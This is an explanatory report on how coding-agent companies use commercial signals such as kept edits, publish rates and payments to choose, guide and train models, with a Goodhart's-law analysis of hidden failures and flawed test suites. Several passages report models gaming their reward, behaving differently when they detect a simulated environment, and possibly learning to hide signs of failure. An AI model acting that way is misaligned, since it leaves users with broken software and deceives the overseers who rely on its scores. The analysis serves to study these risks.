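# Commercial conversion signals as training and evaluation targets for coding agents

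## Which commercial signals exist and how they reach a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It searches a project's files, edits them, runs commands and reads the results. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its decisions about what information to obtain, what to change, and how to check the effect.

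Some coding agents, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot, work inside a professional programmer's editor. Others, called app builders, serve people who cannot read code. A user of Lovable or Replit types a description into a chat window, looks at the result and asks for changes. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on its platform describe their jobs as non-technical, and that they make websites, internal tools and online shops. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026), by the company's head of growth, reports 1.2 million new projects a week and more than $600 million in annual recurring revenue.

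A company with a widely used coding agent can see whether a user kept an edit, put an app online, came back the next day and paid. A commercial signal is any such record that the company values for its business. Several companies now use these signals to decide which model to run, what guidance to give it, or how to train it. Whether that produces better software depends on what each signal measures.

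### The booking site

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop asks an app builder for a site where customers can book a repair. The app builder produces a page with a calendar and a form. The owner books a test appointment, sees it appear in the calendar and is pleased. But the owner has not tested whether two customers can book the same slot at the same moment, and the code accepts both bookings. This is a hidden failure, meaning that the software looks finished to its user but does not work.

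Three things are at stake in that site: correctness, user welfare and the company's revenue. The software is correct if it does what the owner asked, including in cases the owner has not tried. Programmers usually rely on automated tests as evidence of correctness, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a passing test checks only selected behaviour. User welfare is whether the owner is better off for having used the agent, counting money, time and later trouble.

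The company's revenue can easily fail to reflect whether a site works or is useful to its owner. An owner may pay a subscription for a correct site that no customer uses. Another may finish a good site on the free plan and bring in no revenue. If a bug causes double bookings and the owner buys more credits to fix it, the company earns money from the bug.

A company cannot directly observe correctness or welfare across a million projects, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about. A signal can be a good proxy for revenue but a poor one for correctness.

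### From the first edit to the renewal

The signals arrive in a rough order, and each can appear for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the site works.

| Signal | When the company sees it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit accepted | Within seconds | The suggestion came fast, was short, or looked plausible |
| Edit kept | Minutes to days, depending on when the company checks | Nobody opened that part of the project again |
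| No complaint | At the user's next message, often within the hour | The fault has not shown itself yet, or the user gave up |
| App published | Hours to weeks | A deadline, an attractive page, free hosting |
| User returns | The next day or later | Something broke and needs repair |
| User pays | Often when the free allowance runs out | A low price, or a wish for a web address of one's own |
| User renews | After a month or a year | Moving the bookings elsewhere is too much work |

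The rates for these events come from different products and different kinds of users, so multiplying them together would not give the conversion rate for a single funnel.

Acceptance is the best-recorded signal. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers using a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud accepted 25.7% of its suggestions before a retraining and 35.7% after it. The recording is crude. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the team behind the training framework RLinf, describes an imitation of Cursor's system in which the plug-in logged a rejection whenever the user had not pressed the Tab key within ten seconds, so a user who looked away to answer the phone would count as dissatisfied. Acceptance also varies between users. In a study of its users that Cursor describes, each additional standard deviation of professional experience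 was associated with a roughly 6% higher rate of accepting an agent's edits. The signal hardly exists for the bicycle shop, since the owner judges a preview and never sees the edits one by one.

Edit retention records whether code the agent wrote is still in the project some time after the user accepted it. Cursor calls its version the "Keep Rate", which *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) defines as the fraction of the agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Microsoft report, counts the characters that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

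For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have them logged. About 59% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit, a saved version in the project's history. The share was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything ("vibe coding") and 56% where human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher share may reflect either better-aimed code or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny is hard to dismiss as an explanation, because their security scan found that vibe-coded work introduced about three times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as shared work. The bicycle shop is an extreme case of vibe coding, with an agent writing all of the code and an owner reading none of it.

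The same developers pushed back in about half of all turns by correcting the agent, reporting a failure or interrupting it. Cursor detects complaints by having a language model read the user's reply. Moving on to the next feature, as the owner of the booking site would, counts as satisfaction, while pasting in an error message counts against the agent.

Publishing is much rarer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told the newsletter Growth Unhinged in 2025 that its agent had made more than two million apps in six months and that 100,000 of them, or about 5%, were running in production. Lovable treats publishing as a sign that the user finished the project rather than abandoning it at an obstacle, according to *How Lovable self-improves every hour* (Verbeek, 2026), a talk by one of its engineers. That inference is reasonable for visible obstacles, but it doesn't apply to the double booking,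 which blocked nobody.

User retention, meaning whether someone is still active or subscribed after a set time, also responds to failures that the user notices. *We Gave Our Agent a Vent Tool* (Verbeek, 2026) reports that Lovable's users are four times as likely to leave the platform if they get stuck early in a project. Microsoft uses a less demanding measure for Copilot, the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days.

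Conversion is when a free user starts paying, and the conversion rate is the share of users who do. In the one published test with raw counts, OpenAI's *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion* (2025), between 0.92% and 1.29% of new users of a writing assistant paid. For app builders, paying is closely tied to publishing. Sacra's *Deployments Drive Replit Retention*, which draws on an interview with a Replit product leader, describes users who upgraded to launch an app they could already see was useful. Pricing plans also affect conversion. In the November 2026 snapshot in ChangeRadar's *Lovable*, the free plan stops at 30 credits a month, and the paid plan adds a custom domain and removes the Lovable badge. A shop owner might well pay for the domain and badge removal alone. The paid plan costs $25 a month with annual billing, so the first renewal comes after a year, and none of these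 sources gives a renewal rate.

### Four routes into the agent

Companies feed these signals back into an agent in four ways, listed here from the one that can change the agent's behaviour least to the one that can change it most. They use the signals to choose between finished models, to choose the prompts and guidance a model receives, to shape its training data or a reward model, or to train it continuously on users' reactions. Zhou and colleagues use a similar ordering for agents that learn from experience, and observe that a deeper change influences more decisions and becomes harder to attribute or undo.

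Companies usually choose between finished models with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. HyperWrite, the maker of the writing assistant, randomly gave new users one of three models to find a cheaper one that would not lower the conversion rate. Cursor compares coding models partly on signals from live use, alongside a benchmark taken from its own engineers' sessions (Jain, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). An A/B test puts only weak pressure on models because it can only pick among behaviours they already have, and winning does not train a model that writes double-booking code to hide the fault better.

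Changing prompts and guidance alters the harness, the text and tools around the model, but not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Heule and Katz describe running two harnesses side by side on real users and comparing Keep Rates and complaints. In one such test, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations made so little difference that Cursor dropped the idea.

Lovable goes further and tests its guidance piece by piece. It keeps a library of recurring problems and their solutions, and when a user's request matches an entry, the system adds that entry to what the agent reads. It randomly withholds entries from some of the projects that qualify for them, compares projects with and without each entry, and removes entries that do little for project success or leave more users stuck. An early version of the library was associated with a 2% higher publish rate,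 the share of projects that users put online. Many small selections, repeated indefinitely, can change an agent more than one choice among three models. Still, a human reviewer reads each new entry before it goes in, and anyone at the company can read it later.

Neither safeguard applies to changes in the model's weights. The gentler way to change the weights is to let user behaviour determine what goes into the training data. When Tencent Cloud's system makes a suggestion, it records the code just before and just after the cursor, then tracks the text between them. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats the text now in that position as the correct answer. A second language model trims it to what the developer needed at the time, and further checks remove noise before it becomes a training example.

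Dong and colleagues call the code that ends up in the editor "irrefutable ground truth", arguing that professional users correct mistakes because they are responsible for the outcome. That is a reasonable assumption for developers at a cloud company, though not an irrefutable one. In the bicycle shop example, the same procedure would treat the double-booking code as correct.

The alternative is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a human judgment or action. Reinforcement learning gives each thing the agent does a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the agent's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward model's prediction can serve as that score when no human is there to respond. A predictor of this kind can also be used without changing the agent's weights. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) trained one on data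 from more than 15,000 people to predict how satisfied users of the open-source agent OpenHands would be, and used it only to compare agent designs. Combining its predictions with real ratings gave confidence intervals 40% narrower than those of a standard A/B test.

Online reinforcement learning exerts the strongest pressure. The company updates the weights repeatedly from rewards earned with real users, puts the new version in front of them, and collects the next round. Cursor did this first with Tab, its code-completion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of acceptance, showing it earns on average

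0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

So a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, and a model that maximises the reward makes a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code. The formula doesn't include whether the code runs, so that affects the reward only to the extent that the user notices and cares in the few seconds before pressing a key.

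Cursor later extended the method to Composer, its agent model, using rewards derived from users' responses and partly from the edits the model makes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) does not give the reward formula, but it reports the outcome by edits that persist and by dissatisfied follow-up messages.

A company can train a model by reinforcement learning without including users' behaviour in the reward. Microsoft trained the Copilot model using a reward from a language model that graded each suggestion as good or bad. It then measured acceptances, dismissals and retained characters in A/B tests, mostly as guardrail metrics, which must not get worse regardless of how the main metric changes.

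### How far each signal has travelled

In public accounts, the signals closest to money have had the least direct influence on the agent. Payment has been used to choose a model, but for a writing assistant. Publish rate has been used to judge changes to an app builder's guidance. Only early signals, such as whether users accept a suggestion, leave the code in place or complain about it, are documented as having been used to change or assess trained weights. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a company training a coding model's weights on payment, though a company could do so without announcing it.

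Timing explains a good part of this. Online training works best when the data come from the version being trained, and Cursor can ship a new Composer as often as every five hours. A user who pays after a month may have used up to 144 versions. Payment is also rare. If one user in a hundred converts, the other ninety-nine all produce a reward of zero, and credit for the one payment has to be divided among all the edits the agent made for that user, including the calendar and the double-booking bug. A company with enough records could ease both problems by training a reward model to predict payment from the first hour of a session. The slowest signals would then be available as quickly as a press of the Tab key.

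## The case for letting users who publish, stay and pay decide

Some of the people who build AI products want payment and other late signals to count for much more than they do now. They consider one version of an agent better than another if its users publish, stay and pay more often, even if it scores lower on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them). Josh Bickett, the lead engineer at HyperWrite, makes this case in OpenAI's guide to choosing models by payment, warning that a model with high benchmark scores "may not necessarily lead your users to pay, subscribe, or continue". Bickett tells startups to look for upgrades in "what your users value: a product worth paying for".

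### What a payment reveals

Economists use the term revealed preference for the idea that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their answers to questions. The owner of the bicycle shop knows things relevant to the booking site that no benchmark author could know, such as how long each repair takes or which customers always turn up late, and may not have put any of this in the prompt. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Alibaba team that makes the Qwen language models, argues that people often cannot state everything they expect until they see a result that violates it. Tests written in advance miss such expectations and sometimes contain wrong ones; one test the team examined required a spelling mistake in the output. The paper therefore claims that "users are the most faithful verifiers".

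Paying is better evidence of a sincere choice than a thumbs-up, which is free and which a polite or absent-minded user may give to anything. Lovable's paid plan costs $300 a year, which the shop owner could have spent on stock. Publishing also gives the owner a reason to choose carefully, because the shop's name goes on the page and its customers will see any faults.

The owner may be paying for the custom domain, but this matters less in an A/B test because both groups see the same price and domain offer, so that motive should be about equally common in each. Any difference in conversion between the groups, however, has to come from something users notice. If one version prevents double bookings and the other draws a prettier calendar, the prettier calendar will probably win unless two customers try to book the same slot before the free credits run out.

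The owner is the best authority on what the site was for, but has no special authority on whether it serves that purpose. Someone who pays for the double-booking site is sincere but has not yet discovered the fault. Even a well-informed payment shows only that the buyer expected the plan to be worth at least its price. An owner who values it at $26 a month and one who values it at $500 produce the same payment record, and an owner who cannot afford it produces none. Defenders can reply that buyers who were wrong will stop paying, which is why staying counts as well as paying. That works only if buyers find out what was wrong and can leave without losing too much.

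### Copying the computer but not the person

Cursor's argument for user signals concerns training. Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, which are copies of software projects where the agent can run commands and attempt set tasks. Jackson and colleagues accept that this has worked very well. They point out that simulation suits coding better than robotics, because a copied computer behaves much like the original and a simulated robot arm does not.

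In real use, a person also directs the coding agent, and "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it". A second language model can play the user, but the agent then learns to satisfy that model's imitation of a user, including its mistakes. Training on real sessions avoids this problem because the users are real.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, gives another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment, and they then behave differently, using tricks that earn reward there. The closer training is to ordinary use, the less room there is for this difference in behavior.

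Jackson and colleagues also think that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users. An agent that finds a loophole in a simulation gets a higher score, but in live use, someone who wanted working code is likely to complain. "If our reward truly captures what users want", they write, then raising it leads to a better model "by definition". The argument depends on that condition, and Cursor has had to repair Composer's reward at least twice after the model found ways around it.

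The results so far are positive but small. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to persist and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. Cursor gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The new version was also 10.3% faster, and people may complain less about a faster agent regardless of code quality. Both user measures are closely related to the reward, so they show that the training worked as Cursor intended but are not independent evidence that the software got better.

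When the interviewer asked why Cursor does not skip simulation altogether, Cassano and Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied training infrastructure, gave several reasons, including that a model can attempt the same simulated task many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and 12 succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.75, so in the simplest version of the method, each success counts as 0.25 better than expected and each failure as 0.75 worse. With a real user, the model makes only one attempt. If that user is happy, the training system has no other attempts at the same task for comparison, so it cannot easily distinguish a good attempt from an easy task.

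A failed attempt in simulation also uses only computing time, while a failed attempt in live use wastes a user's time. Users abandon a poor model and then provide no feedback. The model therefore has to be good before users see it, and with live training, in Cassano's words, "we can only make it better". Dzhulgakov calls live training "the cherry on top". Even Cursor, which has taken live training furthest, runs every updated model through its own benchmarks before release rather than letting users decide alone.

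### How Lovable turns stuck users into guidance

Lovable has a stronger commercial reason than Cursor to watch for users getting stuck. A programmer who gets stuck in Cursor can edit the configuration file by hand and carry on, but most Lovable users cannot, so they start again or leave. Verbeek reports that users who get stuck early are four times as likely to leave. This is only a correlation, since people with unusually hard projects would probably both get stuck more and leave more, but it is understandable that Lovable built a system around it.

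The system first uses language models as judges, which read users' sessions and decide whether a project has stopped making progress. They look for several messages in a row asking for the same thing, complaints about what the agent built, and users who give up on a session they would otherwise have continued. A single request for an improvement is not enough. Lovable calibrates the judges against conversations labelled by people, and repeats the check whenever it changes the judges' prompt or model. Verbeek describes the judges' agreement with the labels as high but gives no figure.

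The most useful sessions are those in which a user gets stuck and then unstuck. In an example from Verbeek's talk, a user complains that a website lags when scrolling. The agent's first repair leaves it jumpy as well as slow. Several attempts later, the agent traces the problem to colour gradients on overlaid text, and the judge's "stuck" flag switches off. The system has to distinguish a user whose problem has been solved from one who has just gone quiet.

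Lovable groups similar cases so that it does not need a separate note for every prompt. It then asks another model what information, supplied at the start, would have led straight to the solution. The answer becomes a knowledge entry that contains the advice and a description of when it applies. One entry deals with blank screens that appear when a project contains two copies of React, a popular library for building web pages. Verbeek's accounts differ on who approves new entries. In the written version, a human reviewer does. In the talk, the reviewer is usually another agent, which tries the advice on the cases in the group, and a human handles the uncertain ones.

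When a later user sends a request, a small model checks the recent conversation for signs of trouble. If it finds any, a selector picks relevant entries and a third step condenses them into brief guidance, which the agent reads before it starts work. If nothing matches, the agent works as usual.

When Lovable randomly withholds an entry to test it, it inserts a blank in its place. Lovable uses successful entries more often and removes those that do little. It removes entries because advice about one version of a library goes wrong when the library changes, and Lovable's first knowledge base filled up with outdated solutions. A new model may also no longer need advice that helped the previous one.

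Revealed preference is especially useful here because a benchmark author would be unlikely to think of gradients on overlaid text. Lovable learned about them from one user who kept complaining until the agent solved the problem. The next user with a slow page can benefit without knowing any of this.

The early version of the knowledge base that came with a 2% higher publish rate also reduced the stuck rate by 5%. Verbeek does not give the number of projects, confidence intervals or the rates before the change, and does not say whether the percentages are relative or in percentage points. If 5% of projects are published, roughly as at Replit, a relative rise of 2% would bring the rate to 5.1%, or one more published app per thousand projects. A rise of two percentage points would bring it to 7%, or twenty more.

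The missing sample sizes matter most for individual entries. Lovable would need about 750,000 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in publish rate from 5.0% to 5.1% at the usual significance level. With the 1.2 million new projects a week that Verna reports, it could test the whole knowledge base in less than two weeks. But suppose an entry applies to one project in a thousand and the system withholds it from a tenth of those. After ten weeks the comparison group would contain 1,200 projects, and the test could reliably detect only a rise of about two percentage points, from 5% to 7%. If Lovable judged entries about rare problems by publish rate alone, it would often delete good advice or keep useless advice. The stuck rate may help, since it responds to trouble more directly.

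A larger sample would not help with the booking site. Its owner never got stuck on double bookings, so the judges would find nothing and no entry would be written. If an engineer added one anyway, telling the agent to lock a time slot while a customer is booking it, the advice would prevent the fault. But owners of projects with and without the advice would publish about equally often and complain about equally rarely. Under Lovable's stated rule, the entry should then be removed because it shows little effect.

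Lovable also uses signals other than users' behaviour. Some obstacles come from the platform itself and can't be removed by advising the agent, so the company gave the agent a tool for reporting them to its engineers. One early batch of reports concerned uploaded files that the agent could not copy. Engineers had checked the copying tool and found that it worked, but they learned from the reports that it failed on file names containing spaces. About 20% of reports lead to a usable repair, and Lovable merges roughly ten repairs a day. According to *How Lovable vibecodes production software at scale* (Hedin, 2026), the notice for a talk by the company's chief technology officer, new models also have to pass an evaluation before release.

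### Training on engineers' reactions

*The Verification Horizon* provides the best evidence that users' reactions can make a coding model more accurate, because it used tests rather than users to score the results. Wang and colleagues collected 125,528 trajectories, each a full record of a user's conversation with a coding assistant and the assistant's actions. The users were the company's own senior software engineers, fixing bugs, adding features and designing systems as part of their daily work. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's whole response to it.

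A Qwen model labelled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative about what the assistant had just done. It had to cite the words that justified the label and default to neutral when the reply was ambiguous. It separately recorded whether the engineer's judgment was reasonable, so an engineer who blamed the assistant for following instructions correctly would still count as dissatisfied. It rated 98.9% of the judgments reasonable.

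Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When code works, engineers seldom praise it and instead ask for the next thing. Their complaints are much easier to interpret than their neutral replies. The labelling model assigned high confidence to 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% were about misunderstandings of it.

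Wang and colleagues offer one check on these labels. Replies were negative in 60.8% of rounds in conversations classed as failures, compared with 7.6% in conversations classed as successes. This check is weak because the same model classified both the replies and the conversations.

They then compared three ways of training on the records. Ordinary fine-tuning makes everything the assistant wrote more probable, so the model learns to imitate rejected work as readily as approved work. A reweighted version multiplies the influence of approved passages by 1.2 and of rejected passages by 0.8, so the model still learns to imitate rejected work, but less strongly. The third method, Span-KTO, makes rejected work less probable.

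Span-KTO treats the assistant's complete response to one request as a single span with a single label. For each approved or rejected span it calculates how much more probable the span has become since training began:

*r* = the sum, over all tokens in the span, of log π(token) − log π₀(token)

A token is a word or part of a word, π is its probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The method compares *r* with *z*, a running average of *r* over recent spans. Training then tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Leaving out the weights given to the two kinds of span, the loss is

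−σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for an approved span and −σ(−β(*r* − *z*)) for a rejected one.

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the labels affect the model. For a rejected response of 1,000 tokens, with *z* at 0 and β at 0.01, the value that worked best, *r* is 0 and the loss is −0.5 before training. If training makes every token 10% less probable, *r* falls to about −105 and the loss improves to about −0.74. If training makes every token 10% more probable, the loss worsens to about −0.28. The curve flattens at both ends, so making the same rejected response even less probable improves the loss less and less.

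Live use rarely provides both a good and a bad answer to the same request, and the method does not need such pairs. The model learns to imitate neutral spans, as usual.

Wang and colleagues chose not to train a reward model because, they argue, it would compress users' varied intentions into a fixed and imperfect stand-in that a stronger agent would learn to exploit. Their method still uses a language model to interpret the engineers' words, but it labels old conversations, so the agent in training cannot change its behaviour to win better labels. This avoids one danger of Cursor's approach, but it also means the experiment cannot show what would happen if a company repeatedly retrained its agent on reactions to the newest version. Wang and colleagues leave such online learning to future work.

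Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes for real bugs in open-source projects, it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. The reweighted version gained only one point. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, Span-KTO raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. Its advantage was smallest on OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows its harness's instructions. Span-KTO scored 67.4% there, reweighting 67.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 62.3%.

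These gains are over a fairly weak baseline, a model that had learned to imitate rejected work along with the rest. They also depend on β. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, Span-KTO scored 47.8% at the best value of β and 43.8% at twice that value, while the much simpler reweighting scored 44.4%. Even so, the improvement is good evidence that the engineers' complaints contained information about correctness, because their reactions were not used to grade these tests.

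The training also raised the model's scores from a judging agent on tasks it failed, by 34.5% for efficiency and 26.5% for communication, because the model made fewer pointless attempts and explained problems more clearly. A clear explanation of what went wrong may be the most useful thing a failing agent can give someone who cannot read code.

### From engineers to shop owners

How much of this carries over to an app builder depends on what its users are able to complain about. One engineer told the assistant, "Your database design is wrong; we should use time-range partitioning." The owner of the bicycle shop could not have written that, but anyone could have written another complaint, "I don't see the delete button on the page." Lovable's judges already pick up complaints like the second, and there is no obvious reason span-level training on them would fail. The Qwen result is therefore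 encouraging for faults that users can see, even when the users are not programmers.

The same method could do harm when users cannot see the fault. If an engineer reads the agent's double-booking code and objects, the span is labelled negative and training pushes the model away from such code. But suppose the shop owner gets the same code, tries one booking and then asks for a page with the opening hours. The labelling instructions do not count carrying on with the work as approval, so the span is neutral. Training teaches the model to imitate neutral spans, so it becomes slightly more likely to write double-booking code. Cursor's rule would go further and count the owner's reply as satisfaction, because the owner moved on to the next feature.

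Publishing and paying are less specific signals than any of these replies, because they come without an explanation and apply to a whole project rather than to one response. Wang and colleagues tested a similarly coarse signal by deleting every conversation that had ended in failure or abandonment, a little under a tenth of the total, and fine-tuning on the rest. This brought no significant gain, although labels from the same engineers on single responses did. Deletion is only one way to use a verdict on a whole conversation, and a company with millions of projects might get more out of such verdicts. But its labels would still be coarser than the single-response labels that worked, and they would come from people who know less about the code than those engineers.

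## The case for making working software the target

If the owner of the booking site cannot see that it accepts double bookings, a reward built from the owner's reactions cannot penalise the fault. Many people who train coding agents would therefore run the software and reward the agent only for correctness, regardless of whether the user published or paid.

Developers usually get such rewards from the history of open-source projects. *The Verification Horizon* describes a method that starts from a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and separates the repair from the tests that came with it. The project is restored to its earlier, broken state, and the tests must fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. During training, the agent receives the broken project and a description of the problem. The reward is 1 if the agent's own repair passes all the tests and 0 if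 not.

A test for the booking site could send two bookings for the same slot at the same moment and require the site to refuse one of them. The code that allowed double bookings would score 0, even if the owner was happy with it, and the result would arrive within minutes.

Rewards of this kind have a good record. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) covers the latest results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The article credits reinforcement learning with driving progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That difficulty applies to subscription renewals, which are slow to confirm.

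### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the main theoretical reason to distrust publish rate as a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern (1997) with the better-known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes the target.

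Among the apps people build today, those that look finished are probably more likely to work than those that don't. A company that selects or trains its agents by publish rate could weaken this correlation.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a true goal, *G*, and a metric, *M*, can fail. Here *G* is correctness and *M* is publish rate.

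Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. The metric *M* equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high *M* also selects for noise. Suppose an agent's publish rate is the sum of its correctness and unrelated influences, such as how attractive its pages are, and suppose the two are independent and have equal variance across agents. If an agent's publish rate is ten points above average, only five of those points come from correctness, on average. The agent is still a good choice, but less of an improvement than its publish rate suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless calls it the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a metric is can discount high scores.

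Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Early in training, an agent may reduce visible errors by writing better code. Once it has fixed the easy ones, most of the remaining errors are on tasks it cannot do, and it can raise the metric only by removing the signs of failure. The company would not be able to foresee this from records of the early period.

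Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on something other than the goal. Correct code usually makes an app look finished, and looking finished leads people to publish. If a company trains its agent to polish the preview, the app looks more finished and publishing goes up, but the code is no more correct. The company could get the same result without any training by making the "Publish" button bigger.

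Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An employee whose bonus depends on publish rate has a similar incentive. Something similar can happen with a model in training even if it has no goals, because reinforcement learning can favor a way of raising the publish rate that nobody at the company had thought of.

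The damage from optimizing a metric depends on how far the metric can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it makes things worse. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Software can produce very large gaps. For example, an online shop that charges customers and loses their orders can look as finished as one that delivers them.

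### Two agents and one publish rate

An example with invented figures illustrates the strong form. Users of an app builder publish 50% of the apps that look finished and 5% of those that are visibly broken. The company is choosing between two agents.

| Outcome, as a share of all projects | Agent A builds | A's users publish | Agent B builds | B's users publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 60% | 30% | 55% | 27.5% |
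| Hidden failure | 10% | 5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Visibly broken | 30% | 1.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All projects | 100% | 36.5% | 100% | 45.5% |

Agent B wins by nine points, a lead that a large A/B test would put beyond statistical doubt. Yet B puts fewer working apps online, 27.5 for every hundred projects compared with A's 30. It also puts far more hidden failures online, which make up 38% of the apps its users publish, compared with 14% for A.

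One assumption drives the result, namely that users publish hidden failures as readily as working apps. If *v* is the share of projects that are visibly broken, then

publish rate = 0.5(1 − *v*) + 0.05*v* = 0.5 − 0.45*v*.

This formula does not distinguish working apps from apps with hidden failures. Fixing a visibly broken app raises the publish rate exactly as much as turning it into one with hidden failures, which is often easier.

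Now suppose users discover some of the hidden failures before they publish, and treat those apps like any other broken app. If they discover 80%, A has 60% working apps and 2% undiscovered failures, while B has 55% and 7%, so the agents tie at 62% of projects that look finished. A scores higher only if users discover more than 80% of hidden failures before publishing. That is a demanding standard for people who cannot read code, and how close they come to it has to be measured.

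A defender of publish rate has two fair replies. The first is that real agents may not resemble A and B. A better model may well produce fewer failures of both kinds, and then publish rate and correctness would rank the candidates in the same order. The example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often.

The other reply is that the comparison counts hidden failures as worth nothing. If an app with a hidden failure is worth a fraction *u* of a working app to its owner, then every hundred projects give A's users the value of 30 + 5*u* working apps and B's users the value of 27.5 + 17.5*u*. B's users are better off once *u* exceeds one fifth. A booking site that gives two customers the same slot twice a year is probably worth more than that, since the owner can apologise and rebook. A site that shows every customer's phone number to strangers has a negative *u*. So the argument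 for A depends on how bad the typical hidden failure is, as well as how many there are.

### Tests are proxies too

The main objection to rewarding correctness is that nobody can reward it directly. A verifier is any method of checking an agent's work, and *The Verification Horizon* says that "every verifier we can build is only a proxy for human intent". Goodhart's law therefore applies to a test suite as much as to a publish rate.

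Suppose the company drops publish rate and scores A and B by the share of their apps that pass a set of tests. Assume that every working app passes, every visibly broken app fails, and the tests miss some of the hidden failures. A scores higher than B only if the tests catch more than 80% of the hidden failures. The same threshold applied to users, so switching to tests helps only to the extent that tests catch more hidden failures than users do.

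The tests that developers now train coding agents on have serious gaps. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks from open-source projects. Two language models examined each condition that the tests check. If either model flagged a condition that might reject a correct repair, a coding agent had to write such a repair and show that it failed. If both models flagged a passing repair as wrong, it counted as wrong only once a script exposed the fault.

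Of the 2,001 tasks judged in this way, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs. These tasks were concentrated among those that looked hardest. In the sample used for training, 74% of the tasks that a small Qwen model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models' verdicts are fallible. When two of the researchers reviewed 45 cases without knowing those verdicts, they both found that the task left the disputed detail open in 33. But the difference between unsolved and sometimes-solved tasks also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used labels that other people had made for an earlier study.

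Tests end up this strict because developers wrote them for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and do not set a standard that any valid solution would meet. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation. The tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so many valid solutions failed.

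The opposite error, passing software that is wrong, is closer to the double-booking problem. Zhang and colleagues found that 26% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests were wrong, and they could not determine whether another 37% were correct. A wrong repair might fix the reported problem but break something nearby that no test covers. If a quarter of agent B's passing apps had hidden failures, the tests would be missing about half of the apps B builds with such failures, and B would still be ahead of A.

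Zhang and colleagues then measured how these errors affect training. They trained the small Qwen model on 512 original tasks, and separately on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. The audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three runs. Dropping the tasks the model never solved did not help. When every attempt earns 0, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. The harm comes from flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, because training favours whichever attempts happened to guess a detail the description left out.

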